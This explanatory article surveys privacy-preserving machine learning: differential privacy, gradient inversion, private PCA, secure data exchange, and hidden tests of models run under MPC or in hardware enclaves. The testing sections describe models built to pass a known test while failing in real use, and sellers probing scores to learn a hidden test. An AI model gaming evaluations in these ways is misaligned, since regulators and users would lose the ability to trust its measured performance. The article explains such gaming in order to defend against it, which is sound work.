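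Each round of training also weakens the privacy guarantee. By the simplest rule the values of ε add up, so 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 give a total of 10. One person's record could then make some outcome 22,000 times more likely, which is very weak protection. Capano and colleagues list Chase and colleagues' protocol as using the moments accountant, a way to prove a much smaller total for the same noise. The smaller total comes with a small probability δ that the guarantee fails.

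The guarantee covers one record, but a patient may have many. A patient with 20 records in the training data could face a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 at ε = 0.1, instead of 1.105. The survey lists the protocol as secure only against semi-honest parties that do not collude. Researchers who later extended the protocol reported that, in one case, it cannot distinguish positive gradients from negative ones.

### Why keeping records at each site is not enough

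Capano and colleagues classify this protocol as federated learning. In the basic form, however, each hospital sends its gradient, without clipping or noise, to a server that can read it.

A gradient can reveal the record it was computed from. In logistic regression, if a hospital computes an update from one patient, the number for each weight is (*p* − *y*) · *x*ᵢ, where *p* is the predicted probability, *y* is the true answer (1 or 0) and *x*ᵢ is the patient's value for that feature. The number for the constant is *p* − *y*. Suppose the 42-year-old woman in the diabetes example is healthy, so *y* = 0 and *p* − *y* = 0.136. Her update contains 0.136 for the constant, 5.71 for age and 15.64 for glucose. Dividing the last two numbers by the first gives her age, 42, and her glucose level, 115.

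An update from many patients mixes their values, and a deep network has no simple formula for recovering them, so attackers search for the records instead. In a gradient inversion attack, they make up records, compute the gradient those records would produce, and keep adjusting the records until that gradient matches the real one. Capano and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the server or just one participant can attempt this on the combined gradients.

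Hospitals can hide their separate updates from the server with fairly little computation. Two hospitals agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel when the server adds the updates. But the server still gets the exact total, and the finished model is still open to membership attacks, so differential privacy is needed to address both problems.

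None of the privacy papers in Gilad-Bachrach's dblp bibliography has "federated learning" in its title. In earlier papers, from 2010 to 2012, he worked on distributed training with Ofer Dekel, Ohad Shamir and Lin Xiao. They divided a stream of data into mini-batches for several machines to process, for speed rather than privacy.

### Principal component analysis with added noise

A hospital that analyses its own records and wants to publish the result needs differential privacy but not encryption. Gonen and Gilad-Bachrach (2018) studied this case for principal component analysis (PCA) in *Smooth Sensitivity Based Approach for Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis*. PCA, which is often used before training, replaces many measurements with a few. If each record is a vector *x* of, say, 100 measurements, scaled to a length of at most 1, PCA finds the direction *v* for which the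 average of (*v* · *x*)² is largest. A record's position along *v*, or along a few such directions, then replaces the 100 measurements.

The simplest way to protect the records is to compute *v* as usual and add noise to it. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most *v* can change when one record changes. Global sensitivity is the largest such change over all possible data sets, and local sensitivity is the largest for the actual data set.

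PCA has a very large global sensitivity. If a dataset contains *m* + 1 copies of a unit vector *u* and *m* copies of a perpendicular unit vector *u*′, PCA returns *u*, the more common vector. Changing one copy of *u* to *u*′ reverses the majority, so PCA returns *u*′ instead. The distance between the two answers is √2 regardless of the number of records. Noise large enough to hide this change obscures the answer, which has length 1, and collecting more data does not help.

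But if there are 1,500 copies of *u* and 501 of *u*′, changing one record has no effect on the answer. Gonen and Gilad-Bachrach prove more generally that, with *n* records, the local sensitivity is at most a constant divided by *n* · gap. The gap is the difference between the average of (*v* · *x*)² when *v* is the leading direction and when *v* is the best direction perpendicular to it. In the examples, *n* · gap is the difference in the number of copies, which is 1 in the first and 999 in the second.

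Scaling noise directly to local sensitivity is not safe, because the amount of noise can itself reveal a record. Gonen and Gilad-Bachrach illustrate this with medians. Suppose that a list has 51 zeros and 50 values of at least a million, and that the median of an even-length list is the smaller of the two middle values. Adding or removing any one entry leaves the median at zero, so the local sensitivity is zero and the procedure would add no noise. If the list had one fewer zero, removing another would raise the median to at least a million, so the procedure would add a huge amount of noise, and anyone who saw the published number could tell which list produced it.

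Their solution, smooth sensitivity, also takes account of data sets that differ from the real one by *k* records, but gives them less weight as *k* grows. The noise is proportional to the largest value, over all *k*, of

e^(−β*k*) · *C* / (*n* · gap − *k*)

where *C* is a constant. Once *k* reaches *n* · gap, the leading direction may have disappeared, and √2 replaces the fraction. The noise level now changes by a factor of at most e^β when someone adds or removes a record. For *d* measurements, β = ε / (4(*d* + ln(2/δ))).

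This helps only if the leading direction is very clear. With 100 measurements, ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, β is about 1/458. A lead of 999 copies is far too small, because the noise in each of the 100 coordinates has a typical size of at least 4. With a lead of 10,000, the whole noise vector has a length of about 0.03*C*, which is small unless *C* is large. Gonen and Gilad-Bachrach give proofs but no experiments, and they do not specify the value of *C*.

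The method has the advantage of working with any PCA program. Rival methods add noise to a *d* × *d* table of the data, which can be too big to compute, or take time proportional to *d*⁶. Because *v* and −*v* are equally good answers, the sign a program returns could reveal whether a certain person is in the data, so the method flips the sign at random before adding noise.

Khayatian, Vullikanti and Konar (2025), in *Differentially Private and Scalable Estimation of the Network Principal Component*, found that smooth sensitivity gains little for graphs, such as networks of contacts between people. The leading direction of a graph gives each person a score for how central they are, which can help decide whom to vaccinate first. The researchers wanted to hide whether any particular contact exists. Changing one contact in a real network barely changes the scores, but the noise level from smooth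 sensitivity was still close to the global worst case. This is probably because of the formula for β. The direction has one coordinate per person, so for a network of 3 million people β is about 1/12,000,000 at ε = 1, and a network that differs by a million contacts still counts at 92 percent of full weight.

Khayatian and colleagues instead propose a limit on the sensitivity, test privately whether the graph is safely within it, and release the scores with little noise only if the graph passes. Their method ran 180 times faster on average than an existing one that adds noise repeatedly during the computation, though it needed a slightly larger ε.

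### Encrypted training in 2025 and 2026

Capano and colleagues report that Google uses the federated approach to train next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard, combining masked, noisy updates from phones. Apple uses similar techniques to learn which scenes people often photograph.

Training entirely on encrypted data is still mostly a research subject. Capano and colleagues describe outsourced learning, in which data owners send encrypted records to servers that do all the training under secure multiparty computation (MPC), without seeing the gradients or the model. The owners can go offline after sending their data. Accuracy is better than in federated learning because the servers train on all the records together. On MNIST at ε = 1, accuracy was 95.6 percent, almost the same as when a trusted party trains on the pooled data.

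This approach can be a thousand times slower than ordinary training. Capano and colleagues found it up to 30 times slower than federated learning when neither used differential privacy, and up to 10,000 times slower in the most extreme case. Clipping is a major cause because, to shorten a gradient, the servers have to compute a square root, divide and compare, which are all slow under encryption. A hospital that clips its own unencrypted gradients can use shortcuts that nobody has yet adapted to encrypted ones.

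Only a few of the 22 works in the survey use outsourced learning. All of those rely on MPC instead of HE, and none has public code. Chen and colleagues' HE method depends on bootstrapping throughout, and graphics processors have made bootstrapping much faster, so HE may become more competitive.

For now, the most practical improvement is to do less of the computation on encrypted data. In PEA, the data owners first extract features from their images on their own computers, much as LoLa's clients did with AlexNet, and the servers train only a logistic regression on the encrypted features. On CIFAR-10, this made training 100 times faster and matched the accuracy of a convolutional network. Each owner can also check its images and features before encrypting them, though nobody can examine the combined data.

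## Trading data and testing models without revealing them

A drug company wants to buy anonymized patient records from a hospital, but only if they differ from the records it already has. The hospital will not show its records before the sale, and the few statistics that sellers usually offer are too coarse to show whether the records differ. In *Secure Data Exchange*, Gilad-Bachrach, Laine and colleagues (2016) propose a way for the company to run an agreed calculation on the records before buying, without seeing them. Gilad-Bachrach compared this to a "test drive" when explaining it to Roach (*Microsoft researchers enable secure data exchange in the cloud*).

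### How the exchange works

The hospital encrypts its records with AES, an ordinary cipher, and stores them with a cloud company. Homomorphic encryption would mostly be unsuitable here because its ciphertexts are far larger than the data. In the mode the exchange uses, AES expands a short key into a long string of random-looking bits, called a mask. It combines the mask with the data by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If the data are 1011 and the mask is 0110, the cloud stores 1101. Applying the mask again restores 1011.

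When the hospital approves a calculation, it sends its key to the drug company. The company can now produce the mask, which the cloud lacks, but it does not have the data stored in the cloud. The mask and the stored data are combined only inside a secure multi-party computation (MPC) between the company and the cloud. The company also enters its own private numbers into this computation, such as the coefficients of its disease model.

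This computation uses a garbled circuit. The cloud breaks the calculation into simple logical gates joined by wires. For each wire it picks two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. It then encrypts each gate so that someone with one label for each input can unlock only the correct output label. The company works through the circuit gate by gate without knowing what its labels mean, and at the end the cloud supplies the information needed to read the result.

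The company first needs the labels for the hospital's data. It gets them by oblivious transfer, in which the cloud offers two labels and the company takes one. The cloud does not learn which label the company took, and the company learns nothing about the other. Suppose a bit of the data is 1 and its mask bit is 0, so its stored bit is 1. Because the stored bit is 1, the cloud swaps the two labels before offering them. The company's mask bit is 0, so it takes the label in position 0, which after the swap is the label for 1. The company now has the right label but sees only a random string.

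A dishonest company could flip a bit of the data by using the wrong mask bit, perhaps to make the records look worse and negotiate a lower price. To prevent this, the hospital uploads its data with a short commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the correct choices, and the cloud rejects any others. The cloud also withholds the information needed to read the results until every hospital confirms that it has received a valid coded result, so the company cannot get its own answer while the others get nothing.

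### What the exchange leaves exposed

The full protocol stays secure even if the company and any number of hospitals are malicious, but the cloud must be semi-honest and must not collude with the company. Together, they could use the key to read every stored record it covers. The company also keeps the key if the sale falls through, so a later leak from the cloud would be just as harmful. Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues therefore suggest encrypting blocks of data under separate keys, which the hospital can release and replace individually.

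The cloud does not learn the records, the company's private numbers or the result. In the preprint, the cloud builds the circuit, so it knows the formula, although Roach writes that it does not know what is being computed. The cloud also knows which parts of the data the calculation uses. A company that wants to hide its model has to enter the coefficients as private input instead of building them into the circuit.

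Results can still reveal an individual patient's data. Suppose the hospital approves a request for the total age of 100 patients, then another for the same group without one woman. If the totals are 5,000 and 4,958, she is 42. The exchange adds no noise to prevent this, so the hospital has to check each request against those it has already approved. The protocol also cannot detect whether a hospital has uploaded invented records.

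Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues timed three calculations on a single server with simulated networks:

| Calculation | Records per data set | Fast network | Slow network | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare treatment outcomes at four hospitals | 16.8 million | 0.25 s | 1.9 s | 20 MB |
| Check how well a buyer's model fits two data sets | 16,384 | 71 s | 7 min | 12 GB |
| Train a linear model on three data sets | 1.05 million | 6.6 h | 28 h | 3.2 TB |

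The second calculation is the drug company's test drive. The first calculation is fast because each hospital computes its own averages and variances on unencrypted records, and only these summaries enter the circuit.

These times are for a simpler version that assumes semi-honest parties. The researchers expected protection against malicious parties to add little time, but did not measure it. The preprint also has problems with its units. It gives the traffic for the last two calculations in megabytes, but the second uses 398 million AND gates at 32 bytes each, or about 12.7 gigabytes. Sending that much over the slow network at the stated 40 megabits per second would take about 40 minutes, not the reported seven, so the network speeds are probably wrong too.

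### Why a known test can fail

A hospital that buys a model also needs to test it, but the seller may know the test in advance. In *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018) start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, which drives out honest sellers. They argue that buyers often have access to the product but cannot check it under every condition. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran cleanly in the official emissions test but polluted more on most roads. Regulators had the cars and could have caught this by changing the test.

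A short lemma about AI shows that for any finite test of a task with infinitely many possible inputs and at least two possible answers, there is a model that answers every test case correctly and every other input wrongly. The proof defines such a model. If the test cases make up a negligible share of the inputs a model receives in use, it can score perfectly on the test and still be wrong almost all the time in use.

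The lemma describes the worst case and does not show that sellers can easily build such a model. Getting every answer outside the test wrong would take as much knowledge as getting them all right. But a seller can easily build a model that memorizes the test and does poorly elsewhere, and may do so without intending to cheat if passing the test becomes the goal of development. Buchsbaum and colleagues apply the argument to pedestrian detection in self-driving cars and to medical devices such as robotic surgeons, patient monitors and defibrillators.

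Ordinary machine-learning statistics avoids this problem by assuming the developer chose the model without knowing the test. Another approach gives guarantees if the developer chose from a sufficiently simple class of models, but then a regulator would have to check the whole development process for anything outside that class.

### Fresh, one-time and secret tests

A regulator could write a new test for each model after the seller submits it. The seller then couldn't prepare for specific cases, but people would have to create and label new cases each time. For pedestrian detection, they would need new street scenes with every pedestrian marked.

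With one-time tests, all sellers submit their models on the same day and the regulator then retires the test. The SAT, an admissions exam for American colleges, uses this method and tested 1.8 million students with seven versions in 2017. One-time testing spreads the cost of each test over many candidates, but a seller who misses the date has to wait for the next one.

Buchsbaum and colleagues propose a secret test that a regulator can use repeatedly. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) computes the model's score without showing the test to the seller or the model to the tester. Hiding the model prevents a buyer from copying it, or from arguing for a lower price by choosing cases on which it does badly.

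The scores can still reveal the test. If every case has a yes-or-no answer and the scores are exact, a seller that knows the inputs can change its model's answer to one case at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. This way, it can learn the correct answers to all *n* cases from *n* + 1 submissions. Even without the inputs, a seller can keep the changes that raise the score and gradually fit its model to the test.

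The proposed method therefore adds random noise to the score, compares the result with the pass mark, and returns only "pass" or "fail". This is differential privacy applied to test cases instead of patients. No single case can affect the answers much, so a seller that adapts its next model to those answers learns little about any particular case.

The noise also explains how *n* cases could test roughly *n*² models. To protect the test over *k* submissions, the noise has to grow in proportion to √*k*, while the total score grows in proportion to *n*. The noise therefore remains small compared with the score as long as *k* is well below *n*². The exact result divides this limit by a logarithmic factor.

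### How many test cases the guarantee needs

The theorem has a tolerance α and a failure parameter β. They determine two privacy parameters, ε and δ, and the number of test cases *n*:

ε = α / 13

β = (8δ / ε⁵) · (ln(8/δ))² · ln(2/ε)

*n* = (2 / ε²) · ln(8/δ)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.05, ε is about 0.0038 and δ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which gives *n* ≈ 6.0 million. The guarantee then holds with a probability of at least 90 percent, with a margin of 10 percentage points on each side of the pass mark. If the pass mark is 85 percent, models that would score at least 95 percent in real use pass, those that would score at most 75 percent fail, and those in between could do either.

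Few medical tests are nearly this large. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices cleared in the United States by 2023. The review found sample sizes for 323 of them, with a median of 300. A test with six million cases would be 20,000 times as large, and each case would need a reliable diagnosis to compare with the model's answer. A rare disease may not have six million patients worldwide.

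The *n*² also describes only how the number of models grows, without the constant factors. With the same values, the inequality used in the proof allows only two models for six million cases, and requires about 99 million cases for 100 models.

At this scale, the test would need far fewer cases without the noise. A seller who submits 100 models and sees only "pass" or "fail" can receive at most 2¹⁰⁰ different series of answers. Applied to all the models that could result, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value, gives the same 90 percent guarantee and the same margin with about 3,600 cases. Each further model adds about 35 cases, whereas with noise the requirement grows roughly with the square root of the number of models. By these two bounds, noise reduces the number of cases needed only beyond a trillion models, though a tighter proof could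 lower that threshold.

The printed algorithm also contains an error. It compares the noisy sum of a model's scores on all the cases with the pass mark, but the theorem defines the pass mark for an average. With six million cases and a pass mark of 0.85, a model that answered one case in ten correctly would have a sum of about 600,000 and pass. The algorithm should compare the sum with *n* times the pass mark, which is 5.1 million in this example.

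### The loan experiment

To show that the computation is feasible, Buchsbaum and colleagues simulated a loan application. The borrower wanted an offer without revealing their finances to the lender, and the lender wanted to keep its formula hidden. The lender's model had 32 decision trees with 16 end points each, and used 48 facts about the borrower to predict how much of the loan they would repay. The researchers trained it on data from the company Lending Club.

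Three servers ran the model under MPC to make one private prediction, using a protocol that remains secure if one of them is malicious. The run took 15.4 seconds, including 13.5 for interaction between the servers, and each server exchanged about 125 MB with the others. The experiment did not include the noisy pass mark, but the researchers expected the noise to make no noticeable difference to the time.

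They also write that the time grows in proportion to the size of the data. At 13.5 seconds per case, a medical test with 300 cases would take a little over an hour, which is reasonable for approving a device. Six million cases, run one after another, would take more than two and a half years.

### Is the hidden test fair?

The seller cannot check the quality of a hidden test, so a buyer who wants a lower price could fill it with blurred scans or wrong diagnoses. MPC prevents the buyer from tailoring the test to one seller's model, but not from making it unreasonably hard for every model. Buchsbaum and colleagues leave open how to encourage buyers to provide truthful tests or how to verify them.

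Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, offer a partial answer. The test's owner first commits to every case, which keeps the cases hidden but prevents the owner from changing them later. An auditor then inspects 100 cases chosen at random. If fewer than 95 percent of the cases were sound, the chance of all 100 passing would be only about 0.6 percent. The owner must also prove that it later uses the same test on the model.

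The auditor sees 100 of the secret cases, so the owner has to trust the auditor with them. The guarantee also applies to each case separately, so a test made up entirely of clear, correctly labelled scans from young men would satisfy it and still be a poor test of a device meant for everyone.

### From MPC to hardware enclaves

Soin, Bhatu and colleagues soon applied the idea to medical images. In *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, they used two-party computation so that a hospital could test a vendor's model on its own patients' images without the hospital revealing the images or the vendor revealing the model.

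For language models, MPC has been slow and has required large data transfers. Rajore and colleagues compared it with a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor, using Llama2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. MPC took 12.3 seconds per test case, while the enclave took 0.054 seconds, almost the same as ordinary computing. For all 5,153 cases, MPC would take about 18 hours and send 199 terabytes, while the enclave would need under five minutes of computing and send 26 gigabytes. The MPC version also assumed semi-honest parties and revealed the model's architecture to both of them.

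Later evaluations have mostly used enclaves. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions in place of secret ones. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype that also publishes signed results, so users can check that the model they are using is the one that passed.

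In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call it the first of its kind for a proprietary frontier-class model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Double Blind Evals*. The evaluation institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave, using prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of prompts about harmful content in the local context. The aim was to keep the prompts out of Google's future training data, where they would inflate later scores.

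An enclave normally protects its users from the cloud company as long as that company and the chip maker do not collude. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied the service that checked the enclave's signed report of its software. AVERI also accepted that it could not have all the code that ran Gemini inspected, because some of it was proprietary. AVERI therefore had to place considerable trust in Google. Trask and colleagues disclose these weaknesses and plan to address them. They add that legal agreements and code review now slow such tests more than the computing does.

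Developers can also use enclaves to test medical AI. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Google Cloud and the industry group MLCommons now offer a testing platform, MedPerf, inside enclaves. A developer can measure how a model performs on patients at different hospitals without seeing the patients' data or handing over the model's code.
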